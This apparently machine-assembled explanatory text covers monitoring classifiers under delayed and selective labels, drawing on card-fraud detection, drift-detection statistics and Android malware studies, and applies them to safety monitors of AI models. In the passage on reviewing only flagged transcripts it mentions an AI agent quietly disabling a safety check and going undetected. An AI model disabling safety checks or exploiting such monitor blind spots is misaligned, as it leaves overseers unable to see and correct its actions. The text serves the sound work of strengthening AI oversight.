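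Classifiers trained on old labels perform worse because both customers and criminals change their habits. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues measured this effect by training one classifier on complete labels from the latest seven days, which no company could have in time, and another on eight days of complete labels that were a week old. The first did better on every measure, despite having one day less of data.

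Watching the inputs doesn't make up for missing labels. Solozobov changed the outcomes in a dataset of 1.37 million loans but not the borrowers' details. Four statistics computed without labels stayed exactly the same, because none of them depends on outcomes. Such statistics therefore give no warning if a familiar-looking case starts to deserve a different label. Tests computed on the labels can detect this change, but only after the labels arrive.

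Payments made during the wait for a label can help show whether an earlier one was fraudulent. Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90% of compromised cards have at least one further transaction, and about 70% have at least three. Nguyen and colleagues trained a neural network on the payments before and after the one being scored, using a dataset of over 30 million transactions. It outperformed a similar network that used only earlier payments. This method can't stop the first fraud, but it can move a card up the investigators' queue. An AI monitor could likewise rescore a conversation after later turns arrive.

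### One classifier for each kind of label

The company ends each day with two very different sets of labels. The investigated alerts are recent, but there are few of them, and often more than half are frauds. The older labels cover every transaction, and only about 0.2% of those are frauds. In an earlier paper, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information*, proposed training a separate classifier on each set. The *feedback classifier* learns from the alerts of the last seven days, and the *delayed classifier* from all transactions in the 16 days before that. The score is a weighted average of their estimated probabilities of fraud:

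score = α*P*_feedback + (1 − α)*P*_delayed

They set α to 0.5, so a payment that gets 0.9 from the feedback classifier and 0.5 from the delayed one scores 0.7. Both classifiers were random forests, each averaging the predictions of 100 decision trees.

The experiments used 21.8 million transactions from 2013 and early 2014 and another 7.6 million from the second half of 2014. They assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day and that all other labels arrived after seven days. The figures below are the average share of each day's 100 alerts that were frauds.

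| Training labels | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Older complete labels only | 54.0% | 54.9% |
| Recent alerts only | 60.9% | 59.6% |
| Both, pooled in one classifier | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Both, in separate classifiers | 69.7% | 65.7% |

Compared with pooling, separate training found 13 more frauds a day in the 2013 data and 10 more in the 2014 data, for the same amount of investigators' time. Recall was still low. The 2013 data had about 304 fraudulent transactions a day, so 70 correct alerts amount to 23% of them. (Blocking a card also prevents later frauds, which this figure leaves out.)

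In their 2017 paper, Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million transactions to confirm the advantage of separate training. They also created sudden drift by joining months that weren't consecutive. Precision, counted by card, fell by 7.7% with the two classifiers and by 12.5% with the delayed classifier alone. They tried adjusting α each day according to which classifier had recently done better, but no adjustment beat equal weights. Even choosing the best α in hindsight barely helped, and the best value averaged 0.52.

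The feedback classifier had by far the worst AUROC, but its alerts were more precise than the delayed or pooled classifier's. It had learned to rank suspicious payments, which is all that matters when investigators see only the top 100, but it ranked ordinary payments poorly, and those make up nearly all the data.

### Why pooling did worse

The pooled training set contained 700 recent alerts among about 2.6 million older transactions. Because frauds are so rare, each tree was trained on all the frauds and an equally large random sample of genuine payments, roughly 5,300 of each in the 2013 data. About 300 of the recent alerts were false alarms, and a random sample of 5,300 from 2.6 million genuine payments will include fewer than one of them on average. The pooled classifier therefore learned almost nothing from its recent false alarms.

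A second version of the experiment supports this explanation. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one classifier for each of the 16 older days and averaged their scores with the feedback classifier's. With equal weights for all 17, the feedback classifier counted for 6% of the final score, and precision on the 2013 data was 55.5%. When they raised its weight to 50%, keeping the same kinds of training data, precision rose to 68.3%.

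The two sets of labels also train classifiers for different tasks. A classifier trained on alerts learns to separate frauds from genuine payments that looked fraudulent, while one trained on all payments mostly learns to separate frauds from ordinary purchases. Averaging the two scores puts a payment at the top of the list only if both classifiers score it highly.

Part of the measured gain may come from a feedback loop. Each design's alerts determined which labels it received, so a design with a small initial advantage would also have received more examples of recent fraud. A real system would benefit in the same way, but the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the averaging itself.

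### Missed frauds when reviewers see only alerts

Investigated alerts are an example of *selective labels*, because whether a case gets a label depends on the monitor's score. This makes them a poor measure of how well the monitor works. Suppose a company processes a million payments a week and checks 700 alerts. In the second week, criminals begin a new kind of fraud that the monitor scores as ordinary, while the familiar kinds become slightly more common and easier to catch.

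| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar frauds | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| New frauds | 0 | 800 |
| Alerts checked | 700 | 700 |
| Frauds among the alerts | 420 | 490 |
| Precision | 60% | 70% |
| Missed frauds | 1,580 | 2,510 |
| Recall | 21% | 16% |

The investigators know only the number of alerts and how many were frauds, so the classifier seems to them to have improved. They can't calculate recall from these labels, because every fraud they know about is one the classifier flagged, and the result would be 100% in both weeks. Retraining on the alerts wouldn't help, since they contain no examples of the new fraud. Card companies eventually find out about the new fraud from customer complaints, which they use to train the delayed classifier.

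Automatic blocking hides a different group of cases. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues at Booking.com, 2021) points out that nobody learns for certain whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Many online businesses therefore approve a fixed percentage of transactions whatever their score. This control group gives them unbiased labels, but it means knowingly letting some fraud through.

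### Auditing a random sample

Checking a random sample of unflagged cases makes it possible to estimate recall. Let *yᵢ* be 1 if case *i* is a fraud and 0 if it isn't, and let *cᵢ* be the chance that somebody checks it. Then

estimated number of frauds = Σ *yᵢ* / *cᵢ*

where the sum runs over the checked cases. The estimate is right on average because case *i* adds *yᵢ*/*cᵢ* with probability *cᵢ* and nothing otherwise, so its expected contribution is *yᵢ*. Every case must have some chance of a check. If investigators look only at alerts, *cᵢ* is zero for everything else, and no weighting can bring those cases back.

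In the example, alerts have *cᵢ* = 1. If the company also checks 10,000 of the 999,300 other payments, each of these has a *cᵢ* of about 0.01, and each fraud found among them counts as 100. This check would typically find 16 frauds in week 1 and 25 in week 2.

- Week 1: 420 + 1,600 = 2,020 frauds, so estimated recall is 420/2,020 = 21%.
- Week 2: 490 + 2,500 = 2,990 frauds, so estimated recall is 490/2,990 = 16%.

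The audit removes the bias, but with so few frauds the estimates are rough. The 95% interval for recall is about 14% to 31% in the first week and 12% to 23% in the second, so the company couldn't yet be sure that anything had changed. It would need about a month of audits before the change and another month after it.

Ten thousand checks a week is also 14 times as many as the investigators can do. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, tested a more realistic number on 12 million transactions, using five of each day's 100 checks on randomly chosen cases. Precision was significantly lower than when all 100 went to the riskiest cases. An audit of that size also measures almost nothing, because at a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day find one fraud every 100 days on average, and the data covered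 only 60 days.

For the same effort, auditing high-scoring unflagged cases more heavily than low-scoring ones gives a much better count of near misses, but it helps little with a new kind of fraud that the classifier scores as ordinary. The formula still holds, because each case has its own *cᵢ*.

Inverse-probability weights are less suitable for training. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used them to correct the feedback classifier, its alerts became less precise. The payments most likely to be fraudulent are also the most likely to be checked, so they got the smallest weights. The same correction worked when selection depended on payment size instead of risk.

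Each day, Carcillo and colleagues took 1,000 random unchecked transactions, labelled them all genuine without investigating any, and added them to the training data. About two of the 1,000 would really have been frauds, but precision rose by 5.8%. The sample gives the classifier ordinary payments to learn from as well as suspicious ones. It can't be used to measure recall, because any fraud in it is labelled genuine.

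Recent work by Prati and de Faria tries to use the unlabelled cases without waiting for their labels. It counts each case provisionally, using the classifier's own calibrated probability, so a payment with a 3% estimated chance of fraud counts as 0.03 of a fraud until its label arrives. In their tests, this recovered the true recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and specificity. Any calibration error carries over into the estimate. The new frauds in the example are the worst case, because if the classifier gives them probabilities near zero, the provisional count will leave out nearly all 800.

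### Reviewing only the flagged transcripts of an AI model

Separate classifiers may also help with AI monitors. A few hundred recently reviewed flags would have little influence if a developer added them to the far larger training set of a monitor such as Qwen3Guard. Training a small classifier only on those flags and averaging its score with the main classifier's would give them more weight. If the classifiers were activation probes, both would need activations from the current model. The fraud experiments make this worth trying, but they don't show that it works for AI monitors.

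Like the fraud investigators, a developer whose staff read only flagged transcripts doesn't see the cases the monitor missed, and these cases stay hidden for longer than missed card fraud. Cardholders read their statements and report fraud to get their money back. If an AI agent quietly disables a safety check, or a user extracts instructions for a weapon, there is usually no victim who notices and can connect the harm to a particular transcript. Assuming that a payment is genuine if nobody disputes it within a few weeks is reasonable, but assuming the same about transcripts would be dangerous, because the developer would label missed cases harmless and train the next monitor to pass more like them.

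Random audits therefore matter more for AI monitors than for card fraud detection, and in some ways they are easier. The transcripts are already on file, so reviewers don't have to phone customers. Reviewers can also read a request after the system has withheld the reply, so a developer doesn't need to let some dangerous requests through as a control group.

Rarity is still a problem. Prati and de Faria give a formula for the number of cases *n* that a monitoring window must contain if the chance of finding no labelled harmful case is to stay below ε:

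*n* ≥ Δ + ln(1/ε) / (−ln(1 − π*b*))

Here π is the base rate, *b* is the share of cases that reviewers label at random, and Δ is the delay, counted in cases. If one transcript in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers read a random 1% of all transcripts, they need about 300,000 transcripts to arrive, plus those that arrive during the delay, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful transcript.

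Reviewers' mistakes also matter more here than with card payments, where the cardholder normally knows whether a payment was fraudulent. The monitor in the first worked example catches 750 of the 1,000 harmful cases in a million, so an audit of 10,000 unflagged transcripts should find two or three of the 250 it missed. If reviewers also wrongly mark one harmless transcript in 1,000 as harmful, they will add ten false positives, and estimated recall will drop from 75% to 38%. A second person should read every transcript that a reviewer marks as harmful in an audit.

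AI developers have a large advantage over card companies because they can make labelled cases on demand. They can write dangerous requests themselves or instruct a model to misbehave, and so measure recall on the day the model changes. But staged cases cover only the kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of. In the fraud example, a test of familiar frauds would have put recall at 21% in the first week and 22% in the second, while recall on all frauds fell to 16%. Staged tests are the quickest way to find out whether a model update has damaged a monitor, but developers still need random audits to find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to stage.

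## Statistical tests for noticing that a monitor has drifted

Random audits and staged tests both produce a series of decisions marked right or wrong. An operator must then judge whether a rise in errors is due to drift or chance. Suppose reviewers check 100 of a monitor's decisions each day, chosen at random, and find 5% of the first 1,000 wrong. Then, unknown to the reviewers, an update to the monitored model raises the monitor's error rate to 15%. This example assumes that labels arrive the same day. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) delayed labels by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, and a detector that needed them raised its alarm exactly that much later.

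### Watching the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, works like the control charts that factories use to spot a faulty machine. After *t* reviewed cases, the overall error rate is *pₜ* and its standard deviation is

*sₜ* = √(*pₜ*(1 − *pₜ*) / *t*)

The operator stores the values *p*_min and *s*_min from the point at which *pₜ* + *sₜ* was lowest. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the two alarm levels in their account of a later variant:

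- warning: *pₜ* + *sₜ* ≥ *p*_min + 2*s*_min
- drift: *pₜ* + *sₜ* ≥ *p*_min + 3*s*_min

In the example, the alarms come as follows.

1. After 1,000 cases, *p*_min is 0.05 and *s*_min is 0.0069. The warning level is therefore 0.0638 and the drift level 0.0707.
2. After about 70 more cases, with errors now at 15%, *pₜ* + *sₜ* passes the warning level.
3. After about 160 more cases, the overall error rate is 6.4% and *sₜ* is 0.0072. Their sum passes the drift level, so the alarm comes on the second day.

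The overall rate is still only 6.4% because the 1,000 old cases dilute the new ones. A longer history dilutes them more. If the reviewers had checked 10,000 cases before the update, the drift alarm would have taken about 450 new cases to trigger. RDDM, the variant that Khan and Sadaoui describe, discards old cases for this reason.

DDM can also raise a false alarm after an error-free start. Software commonly begins testing after 30 cases, and at a true error rate of 5% there is a 21% chance that the first 30 contain no errors. *p*_min and *s*_min are then both zero, so the next error raises a drift alarm.

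The *Page-Hinkley test* descends from a quality-control method that the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954. Let *xᵢ* be 1 if decision *i* was wrong and 0 if it was right, and let *x̄ᵢ* be the average of all results up to that point. The test keeps a running sum,

*mₜ* = Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄ᵢ* − δ)

and raises an alarm when *mₜ* exceeds its lowest value so far by more than λ. The allowance δ makes the sum sink slowly while the error rate is steady, so that small fluctuations don't accumulate. A larger δ prevents more false alarms but hides small rises in the error rate. A larger λ also prevents false alarms, at the price of a longer delay. With δ = 0.005, the example gives roughly these figures:

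| λ | Cases from the update to the alarm | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 5,000 |
| 20 | 240 | 50,000 |
| 50 | 710 | over 20 million |

At 100 reviews a day, a λ of 10 produces a false alarm about every seven weeks, and a λ of 50 delays detection by a week. The test can also miss a small change because the running average gradually absorbs it. If errors had risen only from 5% to 7%, the sum would have climbed to about 13 on average and then fallen, so a λ of 50 would almost always have missed the change.

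*ADWIN* (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007, avoids comparing the present with the whole past. It keeps a window *W* of recent results and looks for a point at which to cut it into an older part with *n₀* cases and a newer part with *n₁*. It raises an alarm if the error rates of the two parts differ by more than

ε = √( ln(4|*W*| / δ) / 2*m* ), where 1/*m* = 1/*n₀* + 1/*n₁*

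Here |*W*| is the number of cases in the window. The parameter δ, unrelated to the δ in Page-Hinkley, sets the tolerance for false alarms. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older part of the window, so the operator also learns roughly when the change began.

With the usual δ of 0.002, this formula would take about 4,200 cases to detect the rise from 5% to 15%. It is so slow because it holds for any results between 0 and 1, however widely they vary, and errors at a rate of 5% vary much less than that. Common software therefore uses a second formula, which includes the variance σ² of the results in the window:

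ε = √(2σ²*L* / *m*) + 2*L* / 3*m*, where *L* = ln(2 ln|*W*| / δ)

The alarm then comes after about 280 cases. Making δ a hundred times smaller roughly doubles the delay, to 590.

The results of all three tests depend on which errors the operator counts. In a random sample nearly every case is harmless, so nearly every error is a false alarm. In the first worked example, lowering every score by 0.5 reduced recall but made false alarms much rarer, so the overall error rate fell from 1.02% to 0.28%. DDM and Page-Hinkley respond only to a rise in errors, so they would not have detected the change. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, argue that in general tests should respond only to a rise in errors, because only a loss of performance calls for action. This is a poor rule for a safety monitor unless the operator tests harmful and harmless cases separately.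 Random audits find too few harmful cases for a separate test, so the operator would have to stage most of them.

### Tests that need no labels

A monitor scores every case, whether or not anyone reviews it, so an operator can compare new scores with stored ones immediately. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test* measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions,

*D* = max |*F*_old(*s*) − *F*_new(*s*)|

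where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. Raising harmless scores by 0.5, as in the worked example, makes *D* about 0.20. With *n* scores on each side, chance alone pushes *D* above 1.36√(2/*n*) only 5% of the time, and this limit falls below 0.20 at about 100 scores. A busy service collects that many in seconds, while the tests on reviewed decisions needed days.

The KS test handles one number per case. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare whole vectors, such as activations. It starts from a measure of similarity between two vectors,

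*k*(*u*, *v*) = exp(−‖*u* − *v*‖² / 2σ²)

which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is then

MMD² = average *k* within the old cases + average *k* within the new cases − 2 × average *k* between old and new

If both groups come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal, so the result is near zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the operator shuffles the cases between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. The result depends heavily on the width σ, because every vector resembles only itself if σ is too small, and all vectors look alike if it is too large.

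Neither these two tests nor the statistics that Solozobov computed without labels can detect a change in P(*y* | *x*) that leaves P(*x*) unchanged. Suppose a text monitor scores ordinary questions at 0.1 and requests for attack code at 0.4, and flags any prompt that scores above 0.5. The table shows 1,000 requests from each of three situations.

| Situation | Ordinary questions | Requests for attack code | Harmful requests |
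|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 900 | 100 | 1 |
| The model learns to write working attack code | 900 | 100 | 60 |
| Instead, a security course sends its students to the old model | 800 | 200 | 2 |

When the model gains the skill, the monitor goes from missing one harmful request to missing 60. The prompts and their scores haven't changed, so *D* and the expected value of MMD² are both 0. When the students arrive, *D* is 0.10, well above the limit of 0.061 for samples of this size, and the KS test raises an alarm, even though a given request is no more likely to be harmful than before and the monitor judges it just as well.

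Experiments confirm both halves of the example. Oda tested the detector D3, which trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. D3 detected every change in the inputs and missed every change in how inputs related to labels. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested another input-only detector, ABCD(X), on seven real datasets. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of changes detected and has a maximum of 1. ABCD(X) scored 0.98 when they scrambled the order of the input features and 0 when they swapped labels.

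False alarms on harmless changes are common too. Shire and Kim used the KS test to compare the scores of stored harmless prompts before and after real model updates. The test flagged nearly all of the updates that had at least doubled or halved the false positive rate, but it flagged 46% of the other updates as well. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent when a monitor received varied traffic like that of a real service, unless the threshold had been set on such traffic.

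Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, run once a day, has a 79% chance of raising at least one in a month. To address this, Leong ran the detector on 50 streams in which nothing changed, recorded the highest value of *D* in each, and set the threshold near the top of those values.

Small batches also need a remedy because they can cause false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, sorts cases into ten bins and compares each bin's share of cases with its share in a reference sample. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200. Fifty cases leave about five per bin, and a count that small can change considerably by chance. The KS test gave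 a false alarm on less than one day in 30 at every batch size. MMD at its default settings gave equally few false alarms but also missed almost every change that Singh introduced, so an operator who applies it to activations should first check that it can detect a known shift. Singh credits a stricter significance level with cutting false alarms, but the detailed results show identical counts with and without it.

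A few labels can fill part of the gap. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the detector CDSeer, built partly at the telecoms company Ericsson. It works in four steps.

1. Group recent cases into clusters of similar ones.
2. Have experts label a sample from each cluster, at most 1% of the cases in all.
3. Spread those labels to neighbouring cases, and train a second classifier, the "inspector", on the result.
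4. Apply DDM or Page-Hinkley to the rate at which the inspector and the deployed classifier disagree.

On an Ericsson dataset, CDSeer's alarms were 57% more precise than those of the best earlier method of this type, and it used 99% fewer labels. It would work well on the attack-code example because a handful of labels on those 100 requests would show that most had become harmful. It would work less well on one harmful case among hundreds of similar harmless ones, because the experts would probably label a harmless neighbour and the method would spread that label to the harmful case.

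### How the detectors compare

Oda compared detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 cases that changed halfway through, and on streams that did not change. Oda ran each kind ten times.

| Detector | Runs with a false alarm | Changes missed | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on one kind of stream | 56 to 5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 21 to 660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 90 to 690 |
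| D3 (inputs only) | 0% | all changes in the labels | 1,000 |
| Oda's detector | 0% | 0% | 500 to 1,650 |

Oda's detector trains two classifiers to predict whether a case is old or new, one from the input alone and the other from the input and its label. If the second classifier is more accurate, P(*y* | *x*) has changed. The detector raised no false alarms in 40 runs, which is encouraging, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 9%.

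DDM looks fast but unreliable here. Iovine and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets. DDM and Page-Hinkley, a close relative of CUSUM, gave few false alarms but reacted slowly, while ADWIN was quick but less precise. The findings differ partly because each detector's results depend heavily on the classifier whose errors it tracks, as Iovine and colleagues show with three classifiers on one artificial data stream.

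| Classifier | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Delay in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | CUSUM | 91,195 | 2,858 | 60% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 70,801 | 975 | 40% |
| Hoeffding tree | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
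| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | CUSUM | 28,891 | 841 | 30% |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

DDM's false alarm rate rose from one in 238,000 cases to one in 1,400 just because a different classifier supplied the errors, so a published ranking is a weak guide for an operator with a different monitor. The detection delays also exclude missed changes, so DDM's delay of 358 cases in the last row covers only the one-fifth of changes that it detected.

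Detecting gradual changes in real data is harder still. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors after tuning each on other datasets. The figures below are for gradual swaps of one label for another.

| Detector | Share of alarms that were right | Share of changes found |
|---|---|---|
| SEED | 23% | 59% |
| STEPD | 23% | 54% |
| DDM | 6% | 78% |
| ADWIN | 5% | 27% |
| Page-Hinkley | 5% | 5% |

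SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent errors with older ones, performed best overall, but three out of four of their alarms were false. Page-Hinkley did badly at every setting, possibly because its running average moves along with a slow change, such as a rise from 5% to 7%.

These results probably understate how well the detectors would work on a safety monitor. In the benchmark, the classifier kept learning from every case, so its error rate fell again soon after each change. The error rate of a monitor with fixed weights stays high until somebody acts. On the other hand, the benchmark supplied a correct label for every case immediately, which no operator of a safety monitor can expect.

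Khan and Sadaoui judged drift detectors by the AUROC of a classifier retrained after each alarm. On streams with abrupt changes, six detectors that compare windows of data, including ADWIN, led to AUROCs within 0.01 of each other. The classifiers were poor whichever detector prompted the retraining, with an average AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.61, so the similar scores are little evidence in favour of any detector.

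Leong's study is the only one of these comparisons to use safety classifiers. It tested four, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, on streams that switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A KS test on the scores detected 87% of the switches without also raising an alarm on a matching stream that had no switch. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 40 cases, but it varied with the classifier and the kind of prompt. Using Llama Guard's scores, the test detected prompts with adversarial suffixes after 28 cases on average and prompts in Singaporean English after 94. False alarms occurred in 2% to 9.5% of streams without a switch. The delays are short because the switch changed nearly all of the traffic from harmless to harmful. Leong also points out that the test measured a change in the scores, not a loss of accuracy.

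### When the operator knows the date of the update

A developer who knows when the monitored model changed can revalidate the monitor on the same labelled cases instead of searching a stream for the moment of change. *RADE* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of requests for this purpose and recording the share whose outcome differs between versions. The differences show which cases to inspect, though the new decision may be the better one.

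To test whether the monitor has become worse, the operator counts only the cases whose result changed. Let *b* be the number that the monitor got right before the update and wrong after it, and *c* the number that went the other way. If the update had made no real difference, *b* and *c* would be about equal. *McNemar's test* calculates

χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose that recall on 200 harmful cases falls from 90% to 80%.

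| | Caught after the update | Missed after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Caught before the update | 156 | 24 |
| Missed before the update | 4 | 16 |

Here χ² = 20² / 28 = 14.3, and a value this large would occur by chance about once in 6,000 times. A test that treated the two runs as separate samples would give about one in 200. Pairing is more powerful because the 172 cases with unchanged results, including the 16 that the monitor misses both times, no longer add noise. If *b* + *c* is below about 25, the operator should replace χ² with the exact binomial probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

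Harmful and harmless cases need separate tests here too, because on a mixed test set a gain in recall can cancel out a rise in false alarms.

### How many cases a test needs

If separate groups of harmful cases go through the monitor before and after the update, the number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84√(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)))² / (*p₁* − *p₂*)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the recall before and after, and *p̄* is their average. The constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, which statisticians call 80% *power*.

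| Fall in recall | Harmful cases per group |
|---|---|
| 90% to 70% | 62 |
| 90% to 80% | 199 |
| 90% to 85% | 686 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes more than three times as many cases. A paired test can require fewer. If results change in the same proportions as in the McNemar example, about 108 harmful cases would be enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%. The paired test loses this advantage if the monitor's results before the update don't help predict its results afterward.

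A low false positive rate takes many more cases to confirm. If a monitor's true rate is *F*, the chance of no false alarms in *n* independent harmless cases is (1 − *F*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*F*. An operator who runs 3,000 harmless cases without a false alarm can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. One false alarm raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. To have a good chance of passing, the monitor's true rate must be well below the limit. With a true rate of 0.02%, it has only a 55% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a false alarm. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 prompts wouldn't count as 3,000 cases, because the results for rewordings of the same prompt would be closely related.

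Shire and Kim offer a cheaper check that uses stored harmless prompts and no new labels. Instead of counting the few prompts above the threshold *T*, it uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of all their scores to estimate how much the false positive rate has changed:

estimated ratio = (1 − Φ((*T* − μ_new) / σ_new)) / (1 − Φ((*T* − μ_old) / σ_old))

The operator investigates if the ratio is at least 2 or at most 0.5. In the worked example, a shift of 0.5 in the harmless scores gives a ratio of 3.4. If the mean stays at 0 but the standard deviation grows from 1 to 1.2, the ratio is 2.6, so comparing only the averages would miss a serious change. Shire and Kim tried the check at many layers of several models. It flagged 92% of the cases in which the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, while a rule based on falls in AUROC flagged 2% of them. The check also correctly cleared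 90% of the remaining cases. It is clearly better than the AUROC rule at detecting changes in the false positive rate but, like a threshold reset on harmless prompts, it does not measure recall.

### Variable responses and testing as cases arrive

A frozen probe gives the same prompt the same score each time, so any difference after an update comes from the update. A monitor that reads responses is harder to test because the monitored model may answer differently on each run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them should be due to chance, so an operator can use it to judge how large a difference after an update must be to suggest a real change. The paper also notes that providers update models without changing their names, so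 a company that uses someone else's model may have to repeat these comparisons on a schedule.

Checking the results every day and stopping at the first significant one would bring back the problem of repeated testing. A *betting test* avoids this problem. In the running example, the operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 on the day of the update, multiplies it by 3 after each wrong decision and by 0.895 after each right one, and raises an alarm if it reaches 100. If the error rate is still 5%, the bet is fair, since 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 = 1, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs. If the error rate is 15%, the stake grows by about 7% per case and reaches 100 after about 66 cases, compared with 160 for DDM.

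How quickly the bet detects a change depends on how well the operator guessed its size. With these multipliers, the stake would shrink if the error rate rose to anything below about 9%, so an operator would do better to divide the stake among several bets, each suited to a different error rate. The bet would also fail if it started long before the update, because the stake would shrink to almost nothing while the monitor was still working well. The guarantee assumes that the operator knows the old error rate. Leong had to estimate the corresponding baseline from 500 earlier scores, so the full guarantee didn't apply.

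With enough cases, any of these tests will detect a difference too small to matter. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) adds a tolerance to a test that remains valid under continuous checking, so the test raises an alarm only if the two models' behaviour differs by more than that amount. For a monitor, the operator might tolerate a two-point fall in recall and test for anything larger. It is better to choose the tolerance before the update, when nobody yet knows which choice would delay the release.

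## Malware detection and the choice of when to retrain

When a test shows that a monitor has got worse, the operator must still decide whether to refit it at once, wait for more data or keep to a fixed schedule. Malware research offers useful evidence on this choice because public collections of Android apps record when each app appeared, so researchers can replay several years of change and compare retraining policies.

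### How random splits hide the loss

Drebin, an Android malware detector, turns each app into a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for the user's location, and weighs them with a linear classifier. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, so a classifier trained on one member of a family will often catch the others, but it may well miss a family that appears later. Malware authors also disguise existing programs. The trojan SoumniBot, for example, scrambles the file in which an app declares its components and permissions (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025, *LAMDA*).

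Researchers used to test detectors on apps held out at random. Nearly every malware family in the test set then also appears in the training set, including families that didn't yet exist when most of the training apps were released. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflates a detector's score, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. The score was F1, which is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*.

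| Detector | F1 with random splits | F1 when trained on 2014 and tested on 2015–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

Pendlebury and colleagues propose three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. The malware and the harmless apps must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android didn't have when the malware was written.
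3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

The third rule matters because a high share of malware in the test set inflates F1 scores. With 90% malware in both training and test sets, the two detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even when the data was split in time order, but flagging every app would have scored 0.95. With 10% malware, flagging every app scores only 0.18.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four years of testing. Drebin's F1 was 0.85 when the apps were split randomly into training and test sets, and 0.47 when they were split in time order. In the original study, a neural network with the same inputs deteriorated more slowly than Drebin over two years, but this advantage disappeared over four years. Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files deteriorated less, although the PDF test covered only ten weeks.

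Haque and colleagues followed detectors for longer still, with over a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained on 2013 and 2014, keeping back the last month of each year as a first test. These are the averages for their best detector on that first test:

| Test period | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.97 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.59 |
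| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.47 |

F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 and fell again between 2023 and 2024. These drops are partly due to the base rate, because the dataset has relatively little malware from 2017 and from 2023 onward. But the share of malware missed also rose, so the base rate doesn't explain all of the overall decline.

### How many labels retraining needs

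*DRMD* (2025) notes that studies of Android malware commonly update their classifiers once a month. That convention is a weak reason for an operator to retrain monthly, since Pendlebury and colleagues chose months to get at least 1,000 apps in each test period, rather than because a month had proved the best interval.

They also tested how much labelling a monthly update requires. Each month they labelled the apps with the most uncertain predictions, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier. The last two columns give the average monthly F1 over two years.

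| Share of apps labelled | Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
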